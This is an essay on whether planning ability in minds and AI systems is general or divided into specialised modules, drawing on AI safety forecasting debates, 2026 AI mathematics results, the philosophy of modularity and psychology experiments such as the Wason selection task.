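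Eric Drexler's 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* proposes that advanced AI could consist of many separate services, each performing a bounded task with limited time and resources. One might translate documents, another might design circuits, and others might develop new services when people need them. Together they could do everything a general intelligence could, without any single agent that pursues its own long-term goals.

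Drexler's proposal allows a service to have abilities beyond the task it is used for. Companies now sell the same language model as a translator, a programmer and a customer service agent, for example. The safety of such a service would come from how people divide up the work and check the results. It would also depend on whatever coordinates the services, because a program that combines translation, design and purchasing in one large project has to plan across all three.

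In the Alignment Newsletter (2022), Rohin Shah wrote that he expected rules of thumb to deepen gradually, which fits language models better. Ngo had explained how this could happen by proposing that a system has to start understanding patterns abstractly, and inferring some parts from others, to memorise more and more of them. When the patterns come from the real world, the system gradually builds a model of that world. Yudkowsky accepted this but thought that networks like GPT-3 might stop improving before they reached human depth, as earlier designs had.

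Shah's summary of a related debate between Yudkowsky and another AI researcher, Paul Christiano, includes reasons to expect both sudden and smooth change. A machine that needs 20 parts may do almost nothing with 19, so adding the last one makes a dramatic difference. But developers usually build poor versions of a useful system before good ones, and a measure that many people are working hard to improve tends to rise steadily. Shah found these ideas compatible and believed all of them to some degree. A planner could be like the machine, useless until it can predict, search and keep track of its progress together. However, a delivery plan that gets eight out of ten parcels to the right place is already useful, so planning skill can be useful well before it is complete.

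In an essay drafted in 2023 and published in 2026, Elias Schmied makes the more radical claim that people have no general planning algorithm for AI to reproduce. Schmied argues that human planning is a collection of separate habits learned from other people. Most teenagers who choose a university, in this account, are doing what people around them do at that age rather than searching through possible futures for the best one. Even someone who orders a cake a week in advance may only have learned that food comes after one orders it. On this view, human behaviour looks purposeful because people copied the habits of those who succeeded, and over thousands of years the culture filled with habits that work.

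In a 2026 note, Schmied grants that language models now pursue coherent goals in complicated programming tasks, where they break problems into parts and think of new options when stuck. Schmied attributes this to models imitating human ways of planning and to later training reinforcing the ones that work. If so, a model is unlikely to start planning in ways that were neither in its data nor rewarded.

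Much of Schmied's evidence is introspective, and people are often wrong about how their own minds work. The essay also argues that if people had a general planner serving their desires, drug users would make long-term plans to get drugs, and that most don't. But their lack of planning could equally reflect how strongly they prefer immediate rewards. A larger problem is that some learned habits are very general. A child can learn from a teacher to work backwards from a goal, and the same habit helps with proving a theorem, delivering a parcel or committing fraud. So a model that learned all its planning by imitation could still plan in most of the domains that people write about.

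### The forecasts of 2021 and the mathematics of 2026

A recent proof is a severe test of Ngo's prediction about theorem proving. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's language model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. Williams reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Williams also reported that independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that the proof passed several checkers.

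Yudkowsky had allowed for this. Commenting on Ngo's forecast in 2021, he said he was "pretty fine" with an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis before the world ends. He was much less willing to accept that an AI could safely design nanotechnology, which he called a different order of problem. Both men thought superhuman theorem proving could come before catastrophe, so the proof doesn't show which of them is right, but the kind of system that produced it is more informative.

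*Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) describes the system as one of Anthropic's unreleased models, which Alpöge prompted patiently. It was not a specialist like the programs that play Go. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports an earlier result. In August, a staff member who is not a mathematician asked an unreleased research version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. It failed, but along the way it proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros that matter lie where the hypothesis places them, up from the previous record of 41.6%.

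The model did this in Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programming. It tried 650 ideas without success, and after some encouragement it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself. They wrote hundreds of Python scripts, ran 2,400 commands and reviewed one another's arguments. The model also had copies search for counterexamples and download 54 papers to check that the result was new, and offered to write it up. Besides mathematics, this work required programming, searching the literature and managing a project, which a system limited to formal proofs could not have done.

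OpenAI's results seem to have been produced in a similar way. In October, it published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased internal model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the model had worked on about 4,000 problems, and most results took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of them came from one prompt to one agent. The comparison with ChatGPT suggests that the model is a general language model but doesn't prove it.

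These systems are called "general-purpose" because of what they can do, but they may still have been trained heavily in mathematics. When Anthropic announced the August result, it did not say whether it had given the model extra training in the subject. If it had, the results would fit Ngo's view that ability follows training just as well as they fit Yudkowsky's.

People also did some of the planning. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, stresses that an exceptionally talented mathematician guided the work for months, and doubts that current AI could have done it alone. Alpöge's account, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), supports the point about guidance. He chose the two ideas to combine and found the right setting for them, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. Human guidance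 explains much less of the August result, where the staff member contributed little beyond messages such as "keep going", or of the October results that came from a single prompt.

Ngo correctly predicted that AI would become superhuman at proving theorems without a catastrophe coming first. He also expected narrow systems to keep winning until then, which was wrong if he meant systems as limited as those for chess and Go. Yudkowsky was right about the Riemann hypothesis but less accurate about the design. He expected a mathematician built like GPT-3 to need an outer framework, like AlphaZero's, to direct its search. In August, Claude worked with tools and copies of itself, but it chose the mathematical directions on its own.

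The two sides now draw opposite lessons from the proof. Williams thinks AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Mowshowitz reports that after the announcement, Yudkowsky called the Riemann hypothesis the obvious "coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI. Yudkowsky argued that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything one can definitely test, including improving AI itself. This is narrower than claiming that planning skill spreads everywhere, since it is hard to test whether a wedding went as well as it could have.

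Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, finds the order of events encouraging. AI companies have been training their models both to do research and to act independently in the real world, yet superhuman research came first. That supports Ngo's belief that the two abilities can develop separately. But one commenter asked what Snider meant by real-world autonomy and how research differed from it. The question matters because a model that runs a research project for a day and a half, as in the August session, is already carrying out a long plan, although inside a computer.

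The route AI companies took to superhuman mathematics doesn't show that other routes would have failed. Companies have commercial reasons to build one model for many kinds of customer, so they would probably have built general models even if a specialized system could have proved the same theorems. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which in 2024 combined a language model with AlphaZero's learning method, solved difficult competition problems in Lean and was much closer than these general models to the prover Yudkowsky had imagined. Nobody has shown how far such a system would get with the computing power and effort that companies have since put into general models.

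## Whether the mind's reasoning is divided into modules: the arguments

The record of AI companies does not settle how far a narrow planner could go, so the human mind is the other test case. Philosophers and psychologists have argued since the 1980s about whether people reason and plan with one general system or many specialised ones. If a mind as capable as ours consisted entirely of specialised parts, it would be much more plausible that a powerful planner could work in only one domain.

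### Fodor's division of the mind

Jerry Fodor's 1983 account lists nine features that modules tend to have, including domain specificity and encapsulation. A module also works fast and starts automatically when a suitable input arrives, and its intermediate steps are not accessible to consciousness. Its outputs are shallow, so it might identify something as a dog but not as a likely carrier of rabies. It occupies a fixed part of the brain, fails in characteristic ways after damage and develops on a characteristic schedule in childhood.

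Fodor did not require a module to have all nine features. He thought modularity came in degrees and called a system modular if it was modular "to some interesting extent". But he suggested that encapsulation was perhaps the most important feature, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it helps explain several of the others. A system that uses little information can finish quickly. If it has no access to a person's wishes, it will run whether or not the person wants it to, which is why English speakers can't hear spoken English as noise.

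Fodor thought that perception and language are modular. In his account, they turn what reaches the senses into a description of the world and pass it to central systems, which determine what we believe and do. He argued that the central systems cannot be modular, and a planning problem illustrates his reasoning.

Suppose a dispatcher at a haulage firm has to get a wedding cake to a village on Saturday afternoon. The plan depends on roads, vans and opening hours, but a heatwave, a cup final in the village or the only free driver's bad back could also ruin it. Nobody could list in advance every kind of fact the dispatcher might need. Fodor called this kind of reasoning "isotropic", meaning that anything a person knows may bear on anything else the person has to settle. His own example came from science, where he thought even botany could in principle constrain astronomy.

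Then a driver phones to say that the bridge into the village is closed, although the council's website lists it as open. This morning's van to the village arrived on time, when a closed bridge should have made it late. But this driver has been right about closures before, and the website is often out of date. The dispatcher has to work out which conclusion fits best with everything else. Fodor called this feature of belief "Quinean", after the philosopher W. V. Quine, who held that evidence tests our beliefs together rather than one by one.

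An encapsulated system could not plan like this. If it had access only to facts about roads and vans, it could not take the cup final into account or weigh the phone call against the dispatcher's other beliefs. Fodor considered encapsulation more or less essential to modules, so he concluded that the systems behind belief and planning are not modular. He found this depressing because he thought that the more widely a mental process draws on what a person knows, the less anyone understands it.

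Fodor based much of this on an analogy between individual thought and science. The philosopher Peter Carruthers, in *The Mind is a System of Modules Shaped by Natural Selection* (2004), objects that science is a poor model for one person's thinking because it is a public, collective activity. Scientists can take generations to connect botany with astronomy, whereas the dispatcher has to finish by Saturday and may well forget about the football. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, Fodor's argument works as long as central thinking is fairly wide-ranging, even if people don't consider everything. A dispatcher who remembers the heatwave has used information that a module for deliveries would be unlikely to contain. So human planning is probably not encapsulated in Fodor's strict sense, although it might still consist of specialised parts that share information.

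### Specific problems, specific solutions

Massive modularity is the thesis that the whole mind consists of modules, including the parts that reason and plan. Its best-known defenders are Carruthers, the anthropologist Dan Sperber, and Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who helped found evolutionary psychology, the study of the mind as a product of natural selection.

The case for modules begins with evolution. Our ancestors had to find food, avoid predators, choose mates and deal with cheats. Carruthers argues that natural selection typically responds to recurring problems like these by adding special-purpose parts. The heart and the liver are separate organs that do different work, and he thinks we should expect the same division of labour in the mind. The anthropologist Donald Symons, quoted in Wheeler and Atkinson's *Domains, Brains and Evolution* (2001), wrote that there is no general problem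 solver because there is no general problem.

The comparison with organs is weaker than it looks. Hearts and livers differ because pumping and filtering require different physical structures, but one computer can both play chess and do accounting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the philosopher Richard Samuels has similarly suggested that a few general devices with a library of specialised programs might have solved our ancestors' problems as well as a large collection of specialised devices.

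Wheeler and Atkinson distinguish mechanisms from the information they use. A general mechanism can work on information about a single domain, as in Shakey, an early robot that moved blocks between rooms. Shakey's planning system derived from the General Problem Solver, a program for any problem that people could express in its notation, but the robot's built-in information was all about rooms and blocks. Shakey worked, but very slowly. Later robots designed by Rodney Brooks and colleagues had a separate layer of control for each behaviour, such as avoiding obstacles, and coped with ordinary, changing surroundings in real time. Wheeler and Atkinson take this contrast as modest evidence that specialised mechanisms would have outcompeted general ones among our ancestors.

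But Brooks's robots did tasks like collecting drink cans around a laboratory, which takes quick reactions more than planning. Their success is a better reason to expect modules for avoiding obstacles than for planning how to deliver a cake.

It is also unclear what counts as one problem. Wheeler and Atkinson give the example of a crab's shell, which protects against predators that cut and predators that crush. One could call the shell a fairly general solution to several problems or a specialised solution to the single problem of being attacked. They conclude that the answer depends on how one describes the situation. This matters for planning because our ancestors may have repeatedly faced the problem of reaching a goal by a route nobody had tried before, and a general planner would be a specialised solution to that problem.

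Chiappe and MacDonald (2003), in *The Evolution of Domain-General Mechanisms in Intelligence and Learning*, argue that human ancestors did face unpredictable conditions. Pollen records from Europe show repeated switches between dense forest and cold, dry steppe over the past million years, and some changes in climate took only decades. A mind that relied on fixed solutions for one habitat would have done badly in the next. Chiappe and MacDonald accept that modules suit stable features of the world, such as the three dimensions of space, but they think that unpredictable conditions favoured general intelligence as well. Lundie (2017), in *Darwinian Domain-Generality*, argues instead that pressures from the outside world tend to favour specialised mechanisms, while pressures from within the organism tend to favour general ones.

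The climate record doesn't prove that people evolved a general planner, since an unstable climate would also favour faster learning within separate domains. We can't tell from evolutionary theory alone which of these happened. *Making sense of the modularity debate* (Egeland, 2024) points out that the theory of natural selection explains how useful heritable traits spread, but does not imply that useful mental traits must be specialised.

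### How a general mechanism would recognise success

A second argument for massive modularity is that a general problem solver would have no way to tell when it had succeeded. A good meal, a good shelter and a trustworthy ally each require a different test. All three contribute to evolutionary success by helping people leave descendants, but people have to choose a meal long before they could see that effect. Carruthers adds that many long-run influences on reproduction are too subtle for anyone to notice in a lifetime. He infers that people must have evolved many separate systems for producing desires.

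Chiappe and MacDonald accept that a mind with no built-in goals would flounder, but they argue that evolved motives let it test whether a method has worked. A hungry child, for example, knows that it has when the hunger stops. Hunger doesn't determine the method, so the child can cry, copy an older sibling or make a plan to reach the biscuits. Any mechanism that gets food can satisfy the motive, including a very general one.

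This reply seems right to me as far as planning goes.

In Yudkowsky's notation, evolution had to supply several scoring functions *S*, one for each kind of success, but a single search procedure could use them all. A conventional planner already uses one search procedure for the different goals in its task files. The need for many standards of success is therefore a reason to expect many goals, but it isn't a reason to expect many planners.

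### Searching through everything one knows

Carruthers considers a third argument perhaps the most important. Thinking is a kind of computation, and a computation is useful only if it finishes in a reasonable time. A process that had to consult everything a person knows would never finish. So the mind must consist wholly or largely of systems that each consult only a little of that knowledge.

A thousand beliefs, far fewer than anyone has, can be combined into about half a million pairs, 166 million triples and more than 10^23 sets of ten. A dispatcher could not check every combination for its bearing on the cake before sending the van.

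A system that consults only its relevant beliefs needs a way to identify them. Wheeler and Atkinson explain that if it uses a rule to pick them out, it must also determine which such rule is relevant now. The system also can't retrieve each belief and then decide whether it matters, because it would have to retrieve them all. AI researchers call this difficulty the frame problem.

Samuels replies that Carruthers confuses what a system can consult with what it does consult, and the Stanford Encyclopedia endorses this reply. An internet search engine can draw on the whole web, but it uses an index to answer a query without reading most of it. A mind also has to limit its searches, but it could look up only a small part of its knowledge each time while leaving all of it open to the planner.

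The encyclopedia also cites the philosopher Brooke-Wilson, who argues that encapsulation is neither necessary nor sufficient for keeping a computation manageable. Parcel delivery shows why it isn't sufficient. A planner that has information only about one truck, ten cities and ten packages is encapsulated, but it still has far too many states to search, and excluding other information doesn't help it determine which states to skip.

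Limited search can miss relevant facts, because an index returns only what shares some cue with the query. A dispatcher who thinks about Saturday, vans and cakes may not remember the cup final. People do overlook things like this, so the reply fits human planning quite well. But it leaves part of the frame problem unsolved, since nobody has explained in detail how people so often find the right cue.

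Carruthers describes a simple planning module that can take any belief as input. Suppose its goal is to get a package to London. It searches for a belief of the form "if Q, then the package is in London" and finds one where Q is unloading the package there. It then checks whether it can unload the package there now. If not, it looks for something that would make this possible, and continues backwards until it finds an action it can take or reaches a set limit on steps. The computation stays manageable because the module can do very little with the beliefs it receives.

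The module is too simple even for the three-step delivery from Paris. Unloading in London requires the truck to be there and the package to be aboard, but Carruthers stipulates that the module cannot combine two inputs, so it would succeed only if a single belief already covered both conditions. He admits that human planning is nothing like this, since people can use any form of reasoning and mix ideas from any domain when deciding what to do.

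### What sends each problem to the right module

Massive modularity also faces what Fodor called the input problem. Suppose one module handles triangles and another handles squares. Some mechanism has to tell the shapes apart and send each to the right module. That mechanism must accept both shapes, so it is more general than either module. A mind with modules for every kind of problem would therefore seem to need a sorter that can handle every kind of problem, which massive modularity denies.

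The anthropologist Clark Barrett answered with a comparison to enzymes, which he and Robert Kurzban repeat in *Modularity in Cognition* (2006). Many kinds of molecule mix in a cell, and each enzyme binds only to those that fit it, so the cell needs no sorter. Similarly, light and sound reach both the eyes and the ears, but eyes respond only to light and ears only to sound. Mental modules could likewise share a pool of information and each respond to whatever matched its template.

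This works well when a problem's form shows what kind of problem it is. It is less clear what happens when several modules respond at once. If the dispatcher's cousin offers the firm a suspiciously cheap van, the offer is a purchase, a family favour and possibly a fraud. Three modules might produce conflicting answers, and the dispatcher still has to make one decision that takes account of all three.

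Carruthers proposes that language combines the modules' outputs. People can talk about anything they think about, so the language system must receive information from the other modules, and grammar lets it join ideas from different domains in one sentence. He relies partly on experiments in which disoriented adults stopped combining two kinds of spatial cue while they repeated speech. If Carruthers is right, people have specialised modules but can still make general plans, because language lets them combine ideas from every domain.

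### Modules that can consult anything

Barrett and Kurzban think critics have been attacking the wrong idea of a module. They define a module by what it is specialised to do, and they see no reason why it should be encapsulated. A module may have access to a great deal of information as long as it processes it in its own way.

They also define domains by the form of the information rather than its subject. One of their examples is the rule of logic that takes "if p, then q" together with "p" and concludes "q". The rule applies to any subject, but they call it domain-specific because it accepts only statements of the right form. By that standard, a PDDL planner is also a module, although it can plan deliveries, card games or frauds. People's minds could therefore be massively modular in this sense without their planning being limited to any one subject.

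Sperber's distinction between a module's proper domain and its actual domain leads to a similar conclusion. The proper domain is what natural selection shaped the module to handle, and the actual domain is everything that activates it. A module for recognising faces, for instance, may also respond to a rock that looks like one. Similarly, a planner specialised for moving parcels might be able to plan anything with the structure of a delivery problem, such as moving stolen money between accounts.

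Pietraszewski and Wertz (2021), in *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity*, argue that the two sides have misunderstood each other for decades because they describe the mind at different levels. In their view, Fodor described the mind at the level of a person who has beliefs and makes decisions, and his modules are the parts that operate outside that person's reach. Evolutionary psychologists describe mechanisms that turn inputs into outputs, and at that level there is no person inside the mind for a module to be cut off from. They compare the confusion to looking for the taste of vanilla in a drawing of the vanillin molecule. They recommend that researchers stop using the word "modularity" for the mind and state which level they are describing.

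Egeland agrees that people have used the word inconsistently but denies that this explains the whole dispute. Many researchers on both sides use it to mean domain specificity, and whether the mind contains mechanisms that handle a wide range of content is an empirical question. He also notes that Fodor's later work seems to discuss mechanisms too, which makes it harder to assign each side its own level. He advises researchers to specify which of Fodor's features is at issue and derive predictions that experiments can test.

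That advice is useful for planning in particular. "Planning is modular" could mean only that people have a mechanism devoted to planning, which implies nothing about how widely they can plan. It could also mean that people plan hunts with one mechanism and alliances with another, in which case getting better at planning hunts need not make anyone better at planning alliances. Only the second claim would support the hope that AI planning can stay narrow.

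### What carries over to trained models

The arguments from evolutionary history don't apply directly to AI models. A language model has no ancestors that had to find mates or escape predators, and no genome limiting what it can inherit. Training adjusts numbers throughout the network, so it doesn't have to add one special-purpose part at a time. Whether specialised machinery is the easier solution depends on the network and its training data, not on human prehistory.

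The argument about standards of success is weaker for language models than for people. Pretraining applies a single test to text on every subject, and reinforcement learning uses a checker for each task, so either can improve general machinery. A model may plan worse where good checkers are scarce, but this would be a gap in its training rather than a sign of separate planners.

Tractability matters for any computer, including one running a language model. A typical language model produces each word in a fixed number of processing steps, and any earlier word in its text can influence the result. It can therefore draw on all of that text without an exhaustive search. Such a model can read the dispatcher's emails, road reports and football news together, though it may still fail to connect the cup final with the cake. The need to limit computation is a reason to expect shortcuts and oversights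 in a model's planning, but not modules that are closed off from each other.

A developer who tried to build a broad service out of many narrow planners would face the input problem. A request to get the bride's family to accept a late cake could go to a delivery planner or a persuasion planner. If a general language model chooses between them, that model has to understand both kinds of problem, and the developer would have to check whether it can also plan. Under Barrett's solution, each planner would accept only requests in its own format, much as a PDDL planner accepts only its two files. Someone would then have to translate each request into the right format, and if people did that, the service itself might not need general understanding.

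## What experiments show about separate reasoning modules in people

Arguments from evolution and computation don't settle how far human reasoning is divided into separate modules, so psychologists have turned to experiments. Some psychologists look for topics that people reason about unusually well, or for patients who have lost one kind of reasoning and kept the rest. Others look for situations where people have useful information but don't use it.

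### Four cards and a rule

The psychologist Peter Wason introduced the selection task in 1966. Four cards lie on a table, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show A, K, 4 and 7. An experimenter claims that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. Participants must name only the cards they need to turn over to check the claim.

The answer is A and 7. Only a vowel paired with an odd number would refute the claim, so the A needs checking for an odd number and the 7 for a vowel. Turning over the 4 can't refute the claim, which allows an even number with any letter. A rule of the form "if P, then Q" fails only where P is true and Q is false.

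Very few people see this. *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions* reports that five of the first 128 students to try the problem solved it, while 46% chose A and 4 and 33% chose A alone. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* reports that hardly any more people got it right when Wason warned them against reading the rule backwards and gave them examples.

Now suppose a police officer is checking a bar where anyone drinking beer must be over 18. The four cards stand for customers, with a drink on one side and an age on the other, and they show "beer", "Coke", "24 years" and "16 years". Although the logic is the same as before, most people correctly check the beer drinker's age and the 16-year-old's drink.

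Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird (2017), in *The Wason Selection Task*, pooled 228 experiments. The correct choice made up 19% of answers for abstract rules, 29% for everyday rules about things like travel, and 64% for rules about what people may or must do. These percentages exclude people who gave an answer other than the four standard ones that most studies report. The researchers also counted at least 15 theories of the task and called that embarrassing for cognitive science.

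### The inference to a cheater detector

Leda Cosmides proposed that people solve the drinking problem with a mechanism that evolved for catching cheats. She argued that trading favours benefits people only if they can avoid partners who take and don't give, so natural selection should have produced a mechanism that checks anyone who has taken a benefit and anyone who hasn't met the requirement for it. In the bar, beer is the benefit and being over 18 is the requirement, so this mechanism would lead people to pick the right two cards even if they didn't understand logic.

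The results don't fit the alternative explanation that people reason better about familiar rules. Cosmides, Barrett and Tooby (2010) report in *Adaptive specializations, social exchange, and the evolution of human intelligence* that people do just as well with bizarre exchanges as with familiar ones, such as getting cassava root in return for having a facial tattoo, but do badly with familiar rules about what they have for breakfast. The same pattern appeared among the Shiwiar, who hunt and garden in the Ecuadorian Amazon.

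People might also be good at reasoning about all permission rules, whether or not they involve an exchange. To test this, Cosmides and colleagues varied whether breaking the rule would benefit the rule-breaker, whether the rule-breaker meant to break it, and whether the situation made cheating difficult. Participants looked for violations mainly when finding one was likely to expose a deliberate cheat.

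*Detecting Cheaters without Thinking* tested whether the mechanism works independently of general cognitive capacity. Doing a second task at the same time did not hurt people's performance on exchange problems, but performance on other versions of the card problem depended on how much capacity they had to spare. One would expect this pattern from a module, but also from ordinary language understanding, which is the subject of the main rival theory.

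### Relevance instead of cheating

Sperber, Cara and Girotto argue in *Relevance theory explains the selection task* (1995) that most people interpret the rule as they would any remark, without reasoning about the cards at all. They ask what would make the rule worth saying, then choose the cards that bear on that. A rule that beer drinkers must be over 18 is plainly meant to prevent under-age drinking, so people check the beer and the 16-year-old. When the rule is that cards with vowels have even numbers, which has no such obvious purpose, people take it to mean that there are cards with both, so they pick the vowel and the even number.

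If this is right, an experimenter should be able to make the task easy, whatever its topic, by making the counterexample easy to picture and worth knowing about. Sperber and colleagues tried this with a machine that prints a number on the front of each card and a letter on the back. The rule was always that every card with a 6 on the front has an E on the back, but the story around it varied.

In the easiest version, the machine prints only 4 or 6 and only A or E. It had been wrongly printing some 6s with an A, and the man in charge has repaired it and says it now works. In the hardest version, the machine can print any number and any letter, and the man only suspects a pattern. Of the 21 students given each version, 12 solved the easiest and one solved the hardest. Eight solved each of the two versions that had only one of the helpful changes. None of these stories involves an exchange or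 anyone who could cheat.

They had similar success with a story about a prince who denies that his country has any unemployment. When he claimed that everyone of working age has a job, 70% of students chose the right cards. When he claimed that everyone over 65 is without a job, only 25% chose correctly. Unemployment is a familiar idea that matters in the story, while the idea of a pensioner with a job is neither familiar nor important to it.

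Sperber and Girotto (2002), in *Does the selection task detect cheater detection?*, identify a further problem with some later experiments, which turned the puzzle into a sorting task by asking people directly which cards might represent cheats. They found that 68% of people could pick out possible cheats, but 73% could pick out possible gliders (flying vehicles without engines) and 91% could pick out food that isn't Italian, an arbitrary category.

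They also point out that people must understand a written story before they can recognise an exchange in it. By then, understanding the story has already made two of the cards seem relevant, so a cheater detector would act too late to explain the choice.

These results remove most of the support that high scores on the drinking problem gave to a cheater detector. Sperber and colleagues acknowledge that such a mechanism could still exist and contribute to the same choices. The findings about accidental violations don't settle the matter, because a deliberate cheat is usually more worth knowing about than someone who made a mistake. The relevance theory is also compatible with modules. Sperber and Girotto regard the understanding of what speakers mean as an evolved module, though one that can draw on what people know about drinking laws, broken machines and unemployment.

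### A patient who missed cheats but noticed dangers

Studying people with brain damage can avoid this difficulty. Stone, Cosmides and colleagues studied one such patient, R.M., in *Selective impairment of reasoning about social exchange in a patient with bilateral limbic system damage* (2002). He had injured both sides of his brain in a bicycle accident at the age of 25. The researchers gave him 18 card problems about exchanges and 23 about precautions, such as "If you work with toxic chemicals, then you have to wear a safety mask". The two sets had the same logical form and nearly the same average length.

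| | Precautions correct | Exchanges correct |
|---|---|---|
| R.M. | 70.0% | 38.9% |
| People without brain damage (average) | 71.0% | 69.8% |
| Patient R.B. | 85.0% | 83.0% |
| Patient B.G. | 100% | 100% |

R.M., a patient with brain damage, was as good as other people at spotting someone who had skipped a precaution but much worse at spotting a cheat. Two other patients with extensive damage in overlapping areas didn't show this gap. One of them, R.B., had lost more tissue than R.M., so the amount of damage doesn't explain it. R.M. also didn't tend to fail the problems that other people found hardest. His family said he didn't realise when someone was taking advantage of him.

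This is better evidence of specialisation than anything from healthy students, because relevance alone doesn't explain the gap. A worker without a mask is as easy to picture as a customer who hasn't paid, and just as important to find. But R.M. also had trouble working out what other people think and feel. He may have lost some of his general understanding of people, which he would need to reason about exchanges but hardly need to reason about safety masks, rather than a mechanism for detecting cheats. Stone and colleagues wanted to see the opposite case, a patient who notices cheats but misses dangers, since a single gap in a single patient can always have an unusual explanation.

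The case also doesn't show that the lost ability was innate, and Stone and colleagues don't use it to argue that. Monsieur C. lost the ability to read but could still write, and people have to learn both.

R.M. performed normally on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which one moves a stack of discs between pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Solving it requires looking several moves ahead, so a person can become bad at reasoning about exchanges and still plan well, at least in a puzzle. But R.M. might well have planned a car purchase badly, because he would have misjudged the seller. His model of consequences would have been poor in that domain even if his ability to search through possible actions was intact.

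### The card problem in the debate about AI

The selection task entered the debate about AI when Yudkowsky and Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, discussed how children become honest. Alexander suggested that a child who keeps getting caught stealing might settle on the habit of never stealing, and wondered whether an AI could learn the same way. Yudkowsky replied that children have inborn machinery that shapes what they learn from punishment. One piece of evidence he gave was that people detect cheating better than they solve the abstract card problem. He said psychologists conventionally explain this difference by built-in cheater detectors.

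This is compatible with his belief in a general method of planning, since a mind can have both a general planner and some inborn instincts. He also thought the human genome had little room for instincts. It holds about 750 megabytes, and he guessed that 90% of it is junk and a tenth of the rest concerns how the brain is wired. That leaves 7.5 megabytes, which would have to include whatever makes cheats easier to reason about than letters and numbers.

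Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected that learning could explain the results. Byrnes argued that most people don't understand "if" very deeply but have picked up rules of thumb that work in everyday life. Anyone who hears the words "alcohol" and "under 18" can guess the rule before hearing it. Byrnes predicted that people would do equally well with a rule about not touching a hot stove, which involves no cheating. The precaution problems are very close to that test, and people do as well on them as on exchange problems. However, Cosmides and Tooby attribute this to a second evolved mechanism, for managing hazards, so the result doesn't decide between learning and evolution.

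Others in the discussion pointed to AI models as examples of learned specialisation. The image model CLIP, for instance, developed a unit that responds to Spider-Man, although nobody programmed one. Practice could likewise give a person a specialised mechanism for spotting cheats, even if genes don't specify one.

Researchers can use language models to test whether the pattern can arise without evolution. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) compared several models with people on the selection task and other logic problems. The selection task was fairly hard for both, and every model did better when the rule was realistic. Models and people also tended to call an argument valid when its conclusion was believable, whether or not that conclusion followed from the premises.

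Language models' reasoning depends on content in this way even though they have no evolved cheater detector, so such a detector is not necessary for the effect. People may still have one, because the models learned from text that people wrote. If people have an inborn talent for spotting cheats, the models could have picked up its effects from that text.

One participant also tried the problem on text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022 that is long out of use. It failed the standard version all ten times but solved a version about hands and hot stoves nine times out of ten. The test had a flaw that Sperber and Girotto had already described. The stove version asked which cards to turn over to see whether anyone had a hand on a hot stove. That is the easy sorting task of looking for two features together, so the model may have done better because the question was simpler.

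### Finding a corner in a rectangular room

The selection task tests whether people have special skill in one domain. It doesn't test encapsulation, which would require showing that a mechanism fails to use information the person has. Experiments on how children find their way in a room come much closer to showing this.

In 1994, the psychologists Linda Hermer and Elizabeth Spelke reported an experiment with children between 18 and 24 months old. Each child watched someone hide a toy in a corner of a rectangular room, about four feet by six. A parent then covered the child's eyes and turned the child round until the child was disoriented. When the walls were all white, the room's shape narrowed the choice to two diagonally opposite corners that looked identical, each with a long wall to the left of a short one, for example. The children searched those two corners about equally often and mostly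 ignored the other two, so they had used the shape of the room.

Hermer and Spelke then made one of the short walls blue, which distinguished the two corners. Adults used the colour to go straight to the correct one. The children kept dividing their searches between the two, as rats had done in a similar experiment by Ken Cheng in 1986. The children's failure wasn't due to an inability to see or remember colours and patterns, because young children could use them to find a hidden toy in other tasks. Hermer and Spelke concluded that children regain their bearings with an encapsulated module that uses only the shape of their surroundings. Such a module would ignore the colour even though the child can see it, much as the visual illusion persists after one has measured the lines.

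Adults combine shape and colour, and Spelke and her colleagues proposed that language makes this possible. A phrase like "left of the blue wall" puts both kinds of information into one thought. Children start to use the blue wall reliably at around six, roughly when they learn to use "left" and "right" correctly. In a 1999 study by Hermer-Vazquez, Spelke and Katsnelson, adults who repeated recorded speech aloud during the task searched both corners, as toddlers do. Clapping along to a rhythm did not have this effect. Carruthers relied on these experiments when he suggested that language joins the outputs of separate modules.

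The effect depended on the size of the room. Learmonth, Newcombe and colleagues ran similar experiments in a room twice as long and twice as wide. Toddlers there used landmarks as well as shape, and young children used a coloured wall that they ignored in the small room. Ratliff and Newcombe reported in 2008 that adults in a larger room kept using the coloured wall while repeating speech. In the small room, repeating speech interfered only if the adults didn't know the task in advance, and a spatial task without words interfered at least as much. Some fish also combine a blue wall with the shape of their tank, so language can't be the only way to combine such cues.

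Newcombe proposes instead that people and animals weigh each cue by how useful and reliable it seems. Children give a distant wall more weight than one within arm's reach because its bearing changes less as they move, which makes it a better guide to direction. Suppose a child who has narrowed the search to two corners uses the colour on a fraction *u* of trials and guesses on the rest. The child then picks the right corner with probability *u* + (1 − *u*)/2, so a score of 50% means that *u* is zero and a score of 75% means that *u* is a half. An encapsulated module would keep *u* at zero in every room, but *u* rose with the size of the room, as weighing the cues allows.

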